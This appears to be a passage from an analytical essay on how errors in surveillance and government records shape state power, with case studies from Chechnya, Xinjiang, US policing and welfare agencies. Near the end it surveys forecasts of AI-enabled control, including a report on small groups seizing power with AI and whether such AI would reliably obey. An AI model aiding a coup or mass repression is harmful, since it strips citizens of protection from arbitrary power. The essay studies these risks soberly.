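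The simple formula can't explain this result. If the Russians shelled villages at random, obeying them didn't make anyone safer, so the shelling should have given villagers no reason to obey. Lyall suggests that villagers may have blamed the rebels for attracting Russian fire and pressed them to stop. If so, the villagers' beliefs could have given them an incentive even if rebel activity didn't affect the actual probability of being shelled.

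A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubts that the shelling was truly random. Lyall's matching partly addresses this objection, but it can't account for information that only the Russians had. If they shelled villages where they knew rebels were already weakening, rebel attacks there might have declined anyway. Lyall also warns against using results from 90-day periods to predict who will win a war.

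The short period doesn't explain why his results differ from those in Vietnam, because Dell and Querubin found that bombing there worsened security within a single quarter. A more likely explanation is that Chechen rebels depended heavily on local villagers and could do little to protect them. By 2005, only 500 to 750 active rebel fighters remained, down from at least 10,000 at the start of the war. The Viet Cong had a much stronger organisation, which people could join after an attack.

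The amount of violence may also matter. According to Inkstick, the political scientist Yuri Zhukov examined Chechnya from 2000 to 2012 and then 71 other countries. He found that governments did worst when they used some repression but not enough to stop rebels from fighting back. This might explain why some brutal campaigns succeed where milder ones fail. But the United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives per inhabitant of South Vietnam, so too little violence probably doesn't explain its failure there.

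### Xinjiang

The Chinese government has far more information about people in Xinjiang, in the country's northwest, than either army had about the villages it attacked. SecurityWeek reports that police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from face-recognition cameras, checkpoints, bank records, home visits and devices that detect phones over wifi. The platform flags people as possible threats, and officials have sent some of them to political education camps.

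Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse engineered an app that officials use to communicate with the platform. The app directed officials' attention to people who seldom used their front door, avoided their neighbours, used unusual amounts of electricity or gave enthusiastically to mosques. The code shows what officials were supposed to look for, but not how much each behaviour counted when they decided whom to detain.

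A surveillance flag can be accurate about someone's behaviour and still be nearly useless as evidence of danger. For example, an electricity meter may correctly record high use by a man who owns a welding machine.

The same problem affected police searches of phones. In 2023, Human Rights Watch analysed a police list of about 50,000 files that the authorities considered violent or linked to terrorism. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police in Urumqi, the regional capital, had used the list in nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones. They found listed files on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860. More than half of the files they found were common religious material. The software may have matched the files correctly, but having a recording of the Quran didn't make someone a terrorist.

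Experts cited by the United Nations estimated that the authorities were holding as many as a million of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in camps. Officials could act on the flags quickly. According to a Chinese government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

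Those two groups make up about two-thirds of the people flagged, and officials could hardly have investigated them all carefully in a week. The flags supplied names and an official reason to detain people, and mass detention could proceed without evidence that most detainees were dangerous.

Mistakes on this scale should have weakened people's incentive to obey, since avoiding politics did not guarantee safety. But Uyghurs could not easily leave, and no rebel army could protect them the way the Viet Cong sometimes protected its members. The camps also removed people from society directly, which doesn't depend on anyone's incentives.

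### Face recognition and repression across China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether surveillance technology reduces unrest in China as a whole. They compiled 9,267 reported incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and examined nearly three million government contracts. After local unrest, public security agencies bought more face-recognition technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

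Police may buy cameras where they already expect trouble, so comparing places with and without them would be misleading. Because police can't control the weather, Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that normally makes protests more likely. This weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more face-recognition technology than in places that had bought less.

This is good evidence that the purchases helped the authorities, but it doesn't show how accurate the technology had to be, because the study didn't measure how often the technology identified the right person. Protests could have declined because police caught more protesters, or because people expected the cameras to recognise them and stayed home. Agencies also bought better cameras, which can help officers even without software. The incidents come from a database of news reports, so some of the decline could be in reporting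 if the authorities got better at suppressing news of protests.

Surveillance may also change whom a government represses. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that dictators don't know who secretly opposes them. Without that information, a government may have to buy support by giving benefits to everyone. A government that can identify its most determined opponents through surveillance can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

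Xu compared changes in Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. After a county introduced it, the county spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided less in public services. This suggests that people who never protest can benefit when a government doesn't know who its opponents are, because it has to keep them satisfied too.

The comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have followed similar trends, which may not be true if officials introduced surveillance first where they expected unrest. More arrests also don't prove that police became better at choosing whom to arrest, since they could have made more correct arrests, more mistaken ones, or both.

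The effect of surveillance on ordinary behaviour may not last either. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance makes people in China more likely to follow everyday rules, partly because they monitor themselves and each other, but the effect weakens as people get used to surveillance and learn how risky disobedience really is. A government can therefore benefit for a while when people overestimate *q1*, but it may eventually have to catch enough people to justify their belief.

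### Accuracy for different tasks

Finding one hidden opponent requires the most accuracy. Suppose a government is looking for the anonymous organiser of a protest in a city of a million. If its system flags 0.1 percent of innocent residents, police will have about 1,000 innocent suspects. Twenty officers who can each clear one suspect a day would need 50 days to investigate them all. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would cut this to five days. A ruthless government could detain all the suspects instead, but that wouldn't catch the organiser if the system had failed to flag them.

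Deterring a crowd can require much less accuracy. If the penalty for protesting is 100 and protesting is worth 5 to most people, *q1* only has to exceed *q0* by slightly more than 0.05. Police could fail to identify nine protesters in ten and still keep most people at home, as long as they rarely punished those who stayed there. But police who can arrest only 1,000 people can punish half of a crowd of 2,000 and 1 percent of a crowd of 100,000, and better cameras won't raise that share unless police can also punish more people.

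A government might instead want to sort a population, for example to decide whom to question at checkpoints or exclude from certain jobs. Scores can be useful for this if they are somewhat better than chance. Suppose 10,000 of the city's residents oppose the government, and 4,000 of them are among the 100,000 people with the highest risk scores. Most opponents are outside this group, and 96 percent of the people in it are not opponents. Police who question only this group will still find four times as many opponents per interview as they would by choosing people at random. The drawback for the government is that the 96,000 people in the group who are not opponents may see less point in obeying, especially if good behaviour doesn't improve their scores.

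Detaining a whole group requires the least knowledge of what anyone has done. Officials need to know who belongs to the group and where its members are. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so officials in Xinjiang didn't need an algorithm to identify Uyghurs, and checkpoints and home visits helped find them. Missing addresses could have hindered these officials, as they hindered ICE. Better predictions of who was dangerous would have made little difference to a plan to change the beliefs and habits of a whole population, though they might have spared many detainees if the government had wanted to hold only dangerous people.

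## How faulty systems still add to the power of those who run them

Officials in Xinjiang might have had just as much power without the errors in their files. There are five main arguments that errors do add to an agency's power, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Making the flagged person do the work

When an agency can act on a flag without proving it is correct, the person flagged has to pay to disprove it. Suppose an agency mistakenly bills Joan Pruitt $600. Taking unpaid time off and finding old records to contest the bill would cost her $400, and she thinks she has an even chance of winning. Contesting would therefore save her $300 on average, less than it would cost, so she pays the bill. If the agency's records had been accurate, it would have had no grounds to bill her.

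This argument depends on the assumptions that the agency wins if the person does nothing and that contesting the flag is more trouble than it is worth. Both were true for many people who received Robodebt letters, and the subpostmasters accused because of Horizon could hardly contest its figures.

The agency's power comes from the rule that people must prove their innocence, whatever the quality of its data. An agency with accurate records could impose the same rule, and an agency with terrible records would gain little if it had to prove its case first. But errors increase the number of people the agency has power over, since accurate records would free Pruitt from the bill.

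Giving people more rights over their records may not solve the problem. Most privacy laws try to give individuals control of their data, an approach that law professors Solove and Hartzog (2024) criticise as futile. Using a right to inspect and correct a file also takes work, which Pruitt would have to repeat for every agency and company that has a file on her.

### Choosing among doubtful flags

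In July 2004, Bennie Dean Herring went to a sheriff's department in Coffee County, Alabama, to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator there, Mark Anderson, asked a clerk whether there was a warrant for Herring's arrest. She found none, so he had her call neighbouring Dale County, whose computer showed one. Anderson arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within 15 minutes, Dale County's clerk discovered that the court had recalled the warrant five months earlier.

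Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in her dissent in *Herring v. United States* (2009) that Anderson had a personal reason to look for a warrant. Herring had told the district attorney that he suspected Anderson of involvement in the killing of a local teenager, and Anderson had pressed Herring to drop the accusation. Ginsburg concluded that Anderson wanted to arrest Herring and "consulted the Department's records to legitimate his predisposition".

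Errors give an official with a grudge more excuses to choose from. Suppose an officer would like to arrest any of 50 people, none of whom has a valid warrant. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of having a cancelled warrant still listed in the database, the officer has a 64 percent chance of finding an excuse to arrest at least one of them. If the error rate is 0.2 percent, his chance is about 10 percent.

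Accurate records also leave officials plenty of choice, because many people break minor laws. Anderson could have followed Herring and waited for him to commit a traffic offence. With an accurate warrant file, Anderson would have needed a real offence, so cleaning up the file would reduce this power without ending it.

Police databases are also covering more people. According to the FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; Systems of Records* (2026), the National Crime Information Center may include people connected with active investigations by any agency that uses it, including witnesses and victims. Police can also enter people they suspect of violent misdemeanours before getting a warrant, which they could previously do only for felonies. These entries expire after 48 hours, a sensible protection against the kind of mistake that led to Herring's arrest.

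### Not knowing what is on file

People may avoid lawful activities because they don't know what an agency records or how an official will interpret it. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, examined whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia.

Penney counted monthly views of 48 English-language articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend to the months before the leaks and another to the months after. Monthly views immediately fell by about 995,000, a third of May's total, but the trend didn't change significantly. Two conflicts in Gaza had sent many readers to the article on Hamas, so he repeated the analysis without it. This time, views immediately fell by 24 percent.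 Monthly views had been rising by about 41,000 each month before the leaks, and afterward they declined by about 26,000 each month.

The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on excluding one article. Excluding it is reasonable, since the wars had nothing to do with surveillance, but it makes the result less certain. Overall traffic to English Wikipedia also fell by 15 percent in June 2013, so the leaks could account for only about 9 or 10 percentage points of the drop. Interest in terrorism may have been unusually high that spring because of the Boston Marathon bombing in April, so some of the remaining fall could be a return to normal. The Express Tribune's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that views of articles about US security forces fell much less. This makes a general loss of readers a less likely explanation,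 but doesn't rule out fading interest in terrorism.

Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring what people did online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly below the midpoint.

Other studies he reviews found smaller or shorter effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5 percent drop in Google searches for sensitive terms, though they had no true control group and some people may have switched to another search engine. Sören Preibusch found that changes in people's use of Bing and of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identities, "faded quickly". In an experiment on embarrassing disclosures, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of exposure changed people's behaviour. The evidence seems good enough to expect some self-censorship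 after a scandal, but not lasting self-censorship.

None of these studies measured the effect of error. The 2013 news was about government surveillance, not errors in the government's files. Errors could increase self-censorship, because people who distrust the files have more reason to fear that even reading an encyclopedia will get them into trouble. But errors also weaken the incentive to obey if they make innocent people about as likely to be punished as guilty ones.

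### Records that confirm themselves

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 crimes a month. Police normally record 10 of them, but record 20 where they send an extra patrol. By chance, the file starts with 12 crimes in the northern neighbourhood and 10 in the southern one, so a computer predicts more crime in the north and sends the extra patrol there every month. After a year, the file shows 252 crimes in the north and 130 in the south. The prediction seems to have come true every month, although both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime.

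In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated a feedback loop in predictive policing, using drug crime records from Oakland, California. The records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in some neighbourhoods as elsewhere, according to the American Mathematical Society, while Lum and Isaac's estimates of where drug users lived were much more even. They fed the police records into a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen. The algorithm kept selecting the neighbourhoods where police had already made many arrests. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, explains in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, because even representative records will become unrepresentative if police find extra crime wherever the algorithm sends them.

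PredPol's makers objected that they deliberately didn't predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a strong objection to applying the Oakland result to the company's product, because victims report many burglaries and car thefts no matter where police patrol. Extra patrols should therefore distort those records less than drug records.

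Later field evidence is mixed. The Markup (2021) analysed PredPol's actual predictions and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. But this doesn't show that police patrols had created the crime records behind the predictions. In field experiments in Los Angeles, predictive policing didn't significantly change each racial or ethnic group's share of arrests, so the software doesn't seem to have made arrests more unequal there, though patrols with and without it may have shared the same bias.

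Neither finding shows whether mistaken records later produced evidence that seemed to support them. This could happen, but the best evidence that it happens with PredPol is still a simulation. The bombing of Vietnamese hamlets is better field evidence of a feedback loop, but the bombing made the hamlets less secure, so their lower grades weren't simply mistakes.

### When the law forgives the error

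Herring asked the courts to exclude the drugs and the pistol from his trial. American courts often exclude evidence from an unlawful search, partly to discourage police from making such searches. The Supreme Court accepted that his arrest was unconstitutional but ruled five to four that prosecutors could use the evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that excluding evidence because of isolated, negligent record-keeping errors would not prevent enough of them to justify letting guilty people go free. Courts could still exclude evidence if police had been reckless in maintaining a warrant system or had knowingly made false entries.

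Ginsburg replied that people take more care when carelessness has consequences. Dale County's warrant database had no electronic link to the court clerk's office in the same building, and the record showed no routine checks of its accuracy. She also thought Herring could not realistically sue for damages, because Anderson would probably have had immunity and the department was not liable for an employee's negligence.

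Roberts had some evidence that the mistake was isolated. The Dale County clerk testified that problems had happened "several times", then said she had misspoken and couldn't remember another case. But a department that never checks its warrants is unlikely to know how many are wrong. The ruling gives police little reason to look for errors, because finding many could help a defendant argue that the system was unreliable.

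Excluding evidence would not directly help most innocent people. If police arrested Pruitt on a cancelled traffic warrant and found nothing, she would have no evidence to exclude. She could benefit only if the fear of losing other cases made police keep better records. People who ask courts to exclude evidence were also usually carrying something illegal, which can make the victims of bad records look less sympathetic than they are.

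The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep the records they use in decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to treat those people fairly. In March 2003, the FBI exempted the National Crime Information Center and two other record systems from this duty. The FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2003) argues that investigators can't know in advance which information is accurate or relevant, and that the bureau can't ensure the accuracy of records from other agencies. The center served more than 80,000 law enforcement agencies at the time, according to the ACLU's *Coalition Letter to the Office of Management and Budget* (2003), which asked the government to reconsider the exemption.

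The FBI's first reason makes sense for an unconfirmed tip, which may become important months later, but it doesn't justify exempting warrants, because a court clerk can say whether a judge has recalled one. The second reason is a good reason to make the agencies that submit records share responsibility for them, but not to remove the FBI's duty altogether.

The FBI kept the exemption in 2020 after a privacy group objected. Its *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2020) defends the exemption by citing rules that require police to confirm a hit before acting on it and agencies to review their entries periodically. The FBI also audits agencies every three years. Such safeguards can work. Coffee County's request for a copy of the warrant exposed the mistake about Herring, though only after his arrest. But the FBI enforces these rules itself, and the exemption also covers the part of the Act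 that lets people sue.

The 2003 exemption makes it harder for someone with an inaccurate record to force the FBI to fix it. Nobody has shown that the exemption made the records worse. The audits of the late 1970s found serious errors in the FBI's files even though the duty of accuracy applied then.

### Orwell, Kafka and domination

In *Privacy and Power*, Solove (2001) prefers Franz Kafka's *The Trial* as a metaphor for computer databases, and argues that Big Brother, who watches people in order to control them in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, is the wrong metaphor. In Kafka's novel, officials arrest a man without telling him why, and a court has a file on him that he can't examine. For Solove, the harm in this story is that people are powerless and have no meaningful say in how others use their information. A file can do this harm whether or not it is accurate.

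Robert McDaniel's experience in Chicago resembles Kafka's story. A police algorithm listed him, then 22, as at risk of involvement in violent crime, although he had no record of violence. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that he learned about the list only when an officer arrived unannounced to warn him against committing crimes.

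Solove's argument also counts against relying too much on self-censorship to explain the power of databases. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Kafka* (2011), he says the problems in Kafka's story often don't inhibit people. An agency can have power over someone without changing her behaviour, perhaps because she doesn't know it has a file on her.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices without any check that makes him respect her interests, even if he never uses that power. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel whenever he liked.

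The FBI's 2020 rule creates a similar, though much milder, relationship. The bureau may let someone see or correct a record "in its sole discretion", and agreeing once doesn't oblige it to agree again. A person whose record the FBI agrees to correct is better off but still depends on its goodwill.

On Pettit's account, a mistake leads to domination only if a person or organisation can choose whether to act on it. Accurate records don't prevent domination, since an official with unchecked power could use them as arbitrarily as false ones. Errors make domination worse when they give officials power over people whom the officials would otherwise have had to leave alone.

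### When errors weaken an agency

There is a good case that errors usually weaken the agencies that make them. In Herring's case, the government argued that police don't want to make unnecessary arrests, which use up resources and put officers in danger. False accusations can also lead to expensive lawsuits. And a system becomes less useful, even when it is right, if people stop trusting it, as banks might if they learned that many people in the government's death records were alive.

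False flags waste the time of whoever has to check them. Suppose a computer match produces 4,000 false flags, each of which takes two hours to disprove. The errors weaken an agency that must verify flags before acting, because it loses 8,000 staff hours, about four people's work for a year. If the agency can act first, the people it flagged lose those hours instead, and the errors may bring the agency money.

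Courts can shift these costs back to the agency, but they shift little if each ruling helps only one person, as the early Robodebt rulings did. Compensation may also come too late to influence the officials responsible, who may have left by then, and taxpayers usually pay it.

A free press can show people that their cases are part of a pattern, which helps them find each other and sue together. In Xinjiang, much of the evidence came from leaked files that foreign organisations published, and Uyghurs there had no independent court where they could use it. Even in democracies, a citizen with a lawyer can challenge a false record more easily than an immigrant who fears deportation.

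The most important of these conditions seems to be who bears the consequences of errors, because courts and newspapers restrain an agency largely by making it bear them. An agency that must verify its flags and compensate people promptly from its own budget has a strong reason to improve its data. Without those obligations, it may tolerate errors for years even if nobody there intends any harm.

### Power over individuals and power at the top

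An agency can gain power over many individuals without giving a national leader more control. The Christian Science Monitor's *We know everything about you* describes Solove's view that no central power is using databases to oppress people. Companies, police and thieves all use the databases for their own purposes. The mistaken warrant helped Anderson arrest a man who had accused him, but it did not give the governor of Alabama or the president more power.

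Errors can even weaken a leader's control over his own officials. Suppose a president secretly orders the police chiefs of 100 towns to arrest his opponents, and each chief has a long list of people doubtfully flagged as opponents. A chief could arrest his personal enemies and report that they were the president's opponents. The president couldn't tell from the files that the chief had lied. Accurate records would help him supervise the chiefs as well as the public.

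Faulty records are more useful to a leader who can choose the targets himself and has officials who will obey him. If the courts don't make him justify the arrests, he needs only a plausible excuse for each one. Doubtful flags can provide that excuse when he already knows which rivals he wants to arrest, but they won't help him find rivals he doesn't know about.

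## What forecasts of AI-enabled control assume about accuracy

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI that can break into any computer system and read the world's electronic communications. He thinks a government might use it to find opponents it doesn't already know about, by generating "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government". The list could even include people who had never expressed their disagreement.

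### Listing everyone who disagrees

To make such a list, the AI would have to collect people's messages, match them to the right people and work out what those people think. A complete list would have no false negatives. Amodei's passage on surveillance gives no error rate. He is writing about a future AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, rather than current models, so mistakes by 2026 models can't refute him.

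The same passage mentions an easier task, detecting "pockets of disloyalty" and stamping them out. *Stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly warns that surveillance could make it impossible to organise resistance. A government might not need to flag people very accurately for this, because a resistance group has many members who could give it away.

Suppose a system flags only 20 percent of plotters and 0.1 percent of everyone else. In a group of 20 plotters, it has a 59 percent chance of flagging at least four. In a group of 20 innocent friends, the chance is about five in a billion. Police who ignored single flags and looked for clusters could therefore find more than half of the groups of plotters while rarely raiding an innocent group.

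This calculation assumes that the system's mistakes are independent. If the system misreads a religious phrase as a threat, it may flag half a congregation, and the cluster will look like a conspiracy. Even so, a government could seriously damage organised opposition with a list far less complete than the one Amodei describes.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to the essay, the blogger Zvi objects that surveillance should rank low among worries about an AI that can compromise any computer system. This is a good objection to focusing on the perfect version of the list, since an AI able to make it would give its owner many other kinds of power. The objection is weaker for systems that can find groups but still make many mistakes about individuals.

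Amodei made a more immediate claim in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) he warned that AI could turn this scattered data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Anthropic lost its government contract over the refusal, according to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026).

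This warning relies on linking data, and a comprehensive picture can still be wrong. Lucky Kellener's tenant file became more comprehensive but less accurate when a data bank added his brother's eviction. In a statement quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, employees of leading AI companies acknowledge that today's data streams are "siloed, inconsistent" and take a lot of human effort to connect. They think AI could connect them, but that would not by itself make the data consistent. Two linked files can also contain the same mistake, as they did about Anthony Nel's citizenship.

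These errors don't undermine Amodei's conclusion, however. In the statement, he argues in detail that AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but his main objection to mass surveillance is that it is incompatible with democratic values, which would be true even if the system never made a mistake.

### Watching everyone to stop a few

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a task that demands much more accuracy. He asks what governments would need to do if someone discovered an easy way for one person to destroy a city. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the penalty.

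One possible response is what he calls the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask the wearer to explain or send someone to investigate. Police may arrest people who refuse to stop after repeated warnings.

Bostrom neither predicts nor recommends this system. He doesn't say whether its benefits outweigh its dangers, and he deliberately gives the necklace an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". He says many crimes could nearly disappear "if the system works as advertised", but he warns in a note that bugs or design flaws might become apparent only after a period of normal operation.

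Another note suggests a check on false alarms. The system could show an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and forward it to the authorities if at least ten voted to investigate. If an innocent scene had a 5 percent chance of alarming each citizen, the system would forward it about 3 percent of the time, but this would rise to 55 percent if the chance were 10 percent. The check would work well for scenes that look slightly odd but poorly for those that many people misread.

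False alarms also affect whether the world could afford the system. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP if its price fell to about $140 per person a year. Suppose an officer takes five minutes to dismiss a false alarm and costs $20,000 a year to employ. If the AI raised one false alarm per person per year, monitoring 8 billion people would require about 333,000 officers, at an annual cost of less than $1 per person. One false alarm per person per day would require about 122 million officers and cost about $300 per person a year, more than twice the $140 budget.

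Missed plotters are a bigger problem. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be 8,000 in the world, and a system that stopped 99.9 percent of them would miss eight. The world might survive if those eight each destroyed a city, but not if each could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom acknowledges that preventing such an attack would take "virtually perfect reliability".

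He also thinks that after several attacks, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Precision would then be only about 1 percent, but with one plotter per million people, a system that caught them all could still flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. If it flagged one in 1,000, governments would have to jail about eight million innocent people. A realistic error rate doesn't refute his argument that the world might need such a system, but it may undermine the hope that the system would save civilisation.

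### Forecasts that depend less on files

In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan put a 5 percent probability on a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand.

In his Econlib highlights of the same chapter (2005), Caplan emphasises how quickly the main totalitarian regimes softened after their leaders died. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and Chinese people resumed relatively normal lives after Mao. Neither passage assumes accurate surveillance. Stalin and Mao held power for decades without computer databases, so errors in such databases are not a strong reason to reject Caplan's estimate. Whether a world government could survive a change of leader seems to matter more.

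The argument of *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, also depends little on personal records. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants, but the report warns that a small group with this kind of AI might be able to seize power without them.

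Someone planning a coup today has to know which officers will obey him, and a mistake about one general could ruin the plan. If AI could do the officers' work, he would need less information about their loyalty. He would still need the AI to carry out his orders reliably, and no one can check that by auditing arrest records.

Amodei also argues that repression by autocrats is limited by what their human staff are willing to do. Staff sometimes notice mistakes, too. A clerk's search for a paper warrant revealed that Bennie Dean Herring's arrest was unlawful, although too late to prevent it. An automated police force might never look for the warrant. False flags could also take up less staff time, because machines would follow them up. Errors would then limit the government less, even if its files were no more accurate. Punishing people who obeyed would still weaken the incentive to obey.

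### Models that can read

There is a strong argument that modern AI has made the old audits outdated. Computers in the 1970s could compare names and numbers, but people had to read everything else. David Bader, a computing professor quoted by The Hill, says that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points "used to be computationally impractical". Models can now interpret letters, speech and video on a scale that no human staff could match.

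An article in The Argument draws on a distinction between surveillance, which tracks what people do, and spying, which tries to learn what they intend. It argues that governments have long collected more data than they could interpret, and that AI can now interpret it. For example, the latest models can work out where someone took a photo from the photo alone.

Models can also check a flag before anyone acts on it. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, 10,000 of whom organise illegal protests, and a model flags 90 percent of the organisers and 1 percent of everyone else. It finds 9,000 organisers but also flags about a million other people, so its precision is below 1 percent. Officials would need about 500 years of staff time to spend an hour on each innocent person.

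Suppose a second model reads everything available about each flagged person, keeps 90 percent of the organisers and clears 99 percent of the others. This leaves 8,100 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people, so precision rises to about 45 percent before any official has opened a file. A Massachusetts welfare office in 1982 could have used a similar model to read the burial-trust documents before it cut off anyone's benefits.

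The second model can correct the first only if it has better information or reasons about it better. Suppose 100,000 of the million innocent people have records that would mislead any reader, perhaps because a relative uses their account or because they quote slogans they oppose. If the second model clears none of them but clears 99 percent of the other 900,000, about 109,000 innocent people remain flagged and precision is 7 percent. The witness who picked Robert Dillon from a line-up added little for the same reason.

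Recent tests show the technology can do parts of this work. In Huyut's test of sanctions alerts, language models cleared far more innocent customers than a simple rule did, though they also cleared a few listed people. Lermen and colleagues tested a system that could link many pseudonymous accounts to their owners. Newer models may do better.

But both tests had correct answers to score against. An analyst can find out whether two accounts belong to the same person, but often can't find out whether someone who praises the president means it. A government could train a model on people it had already punished for disloyalty, but the model might only reproduce the police's past mistakes. These results are better evidence for forecasts about identifying people than for forecasts about judging their loyalty.

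### Prediction and the pace of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical that AI can predict what individuals will do, because so much depends on events that aren't in the data. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform society, since organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

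The first argument is a serious problem for any plan to stop disloyalty before it grows or to jail people for attacks they haven't yet attempted. It matters less when a government wants to punish people for what they have already said, because a model can find a joke about the president in someone's messages without predicting what that person will do next year.

Slow adoption might delay AI surveillance, but officials sometimes adopt tools before they are reliable, as Michigan's use of MiDAS and the rapid spread of SAVE showed. A police force that faces no consequences for arresting the wrong people could adopt a faulty system quickly, while a hospital might spend years testing a better one.

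### What an autocrat can learn from AI

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reject the assumption that the country with the most data will benefit most from AI. They argue, in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". They think autocracies are probably at least as prone to bias as democracies, and that autocratic leaders may find this bias harder to see and correct.

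A simple calculation shows how this could happen. A government doesn't need to classify every person correctly to measure public opinion. If its AI flags a share *d* of opponents and a share *f* of everyone else, and flags a share *p* of the whole population, then the true share of opponents is:

(*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose the AI flags 80 percent of opponents and 10 percent of other people. If it flags 24 percent of the population, the formula correctly gives 20 percent as the share of opponents, even though a third of the people flagged are not opponents.

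Then people learn that the government is reading their messages, and opponents become more careful. The AI now flags only 40 percent of opponents, so it flags 16 percent of the population overall. Officials who still assume a detection rate of 80 percent will calculate that opposition has fallen to about 9 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind. They could check this with an anonymous survey, but frightened people have good reason to doubt that it is anonymous.

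AI could still reduce an older source of delusion, which is that officials who fear a dictator tell him what he wants to hear. Private messages may be more honest than their reports. That advantage should last longest if the surveillance stays secret, which is hard if police keep arresting people for what they wrote. But the studies that Penney reviewed found little lasting self-censorship in democracies, so people may hide less than this example assumes, though they would presumably hide more where a careless message could send them to prison.

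*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* uses a mathematical model of dictatorship to explain how a rational leader can end up badly informed. Repression reduces the immediate threat to him but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes bad decisions more likely. Even if surveillance helped him decide whom to repress, he could still be surrounded by people who can't or won't correct him.

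But a badly informed dictator may remain in power. The same work cites Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation as disastrous choices that need not bring down a regime. Farrell and colleagues don't promise that AI will free anyone either, and write in their subtitle that it "makes dictators more dangerous". Their argument gives good reason to doubt that AI will help autocrats govern well, but weaker reason to expect that citizens will escape control, because a government can misjudge the whole country and still know where its best-known critics live.

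### How good a guide are the 1970s?

One way to test the comparison is to ask which past failures an agency could have prevented with unlimited capable staff, which is roughly what AI would provide under optimistic forecasts.

| Past failure | Would unlimited capable staff have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Illinois's computer rejected court outcomes if the prosecutor's form was missing | Yes. Programmers could have changed the rule. |
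| Manhattan prosecutors didn't look up missing outcomes on rap sheets | Mostly. Staff would have had time to search the court files. |
| Police dropped charges without recording what had happened | No, unless the officers recorded it or someone could ask them in time. |
| New York's repository never audited its files | Only if its managers had wanted to know the error rate. |
| Australia kept averaging incomes after tribunals rejected the resulting debts | No. The department could have stopped without any more staff. |

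The first two failures came largely from limits on software and staff time, which AI could relax. An AI agent could contact the court about every arrest with no recorded outcome, including Joan Pruitt's, and ask again each week until someone answered. The school district would then know that her case had been dismissed before deciding to reject her, if the court had kept a record and the district was willing to wait.

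The last two failures were institutional. The agencies had little reason to look for errors or could keep using a method they had reason to doubt, and faster computers don't change that. The third was partly institutional too, because nobody required the police to write anything down. The SAVE case suggests that these problems have outlasted the old technology. If someone had told it to, an AI could quickly have checked the proof of citizenship that Texas already held for some flagged voters.

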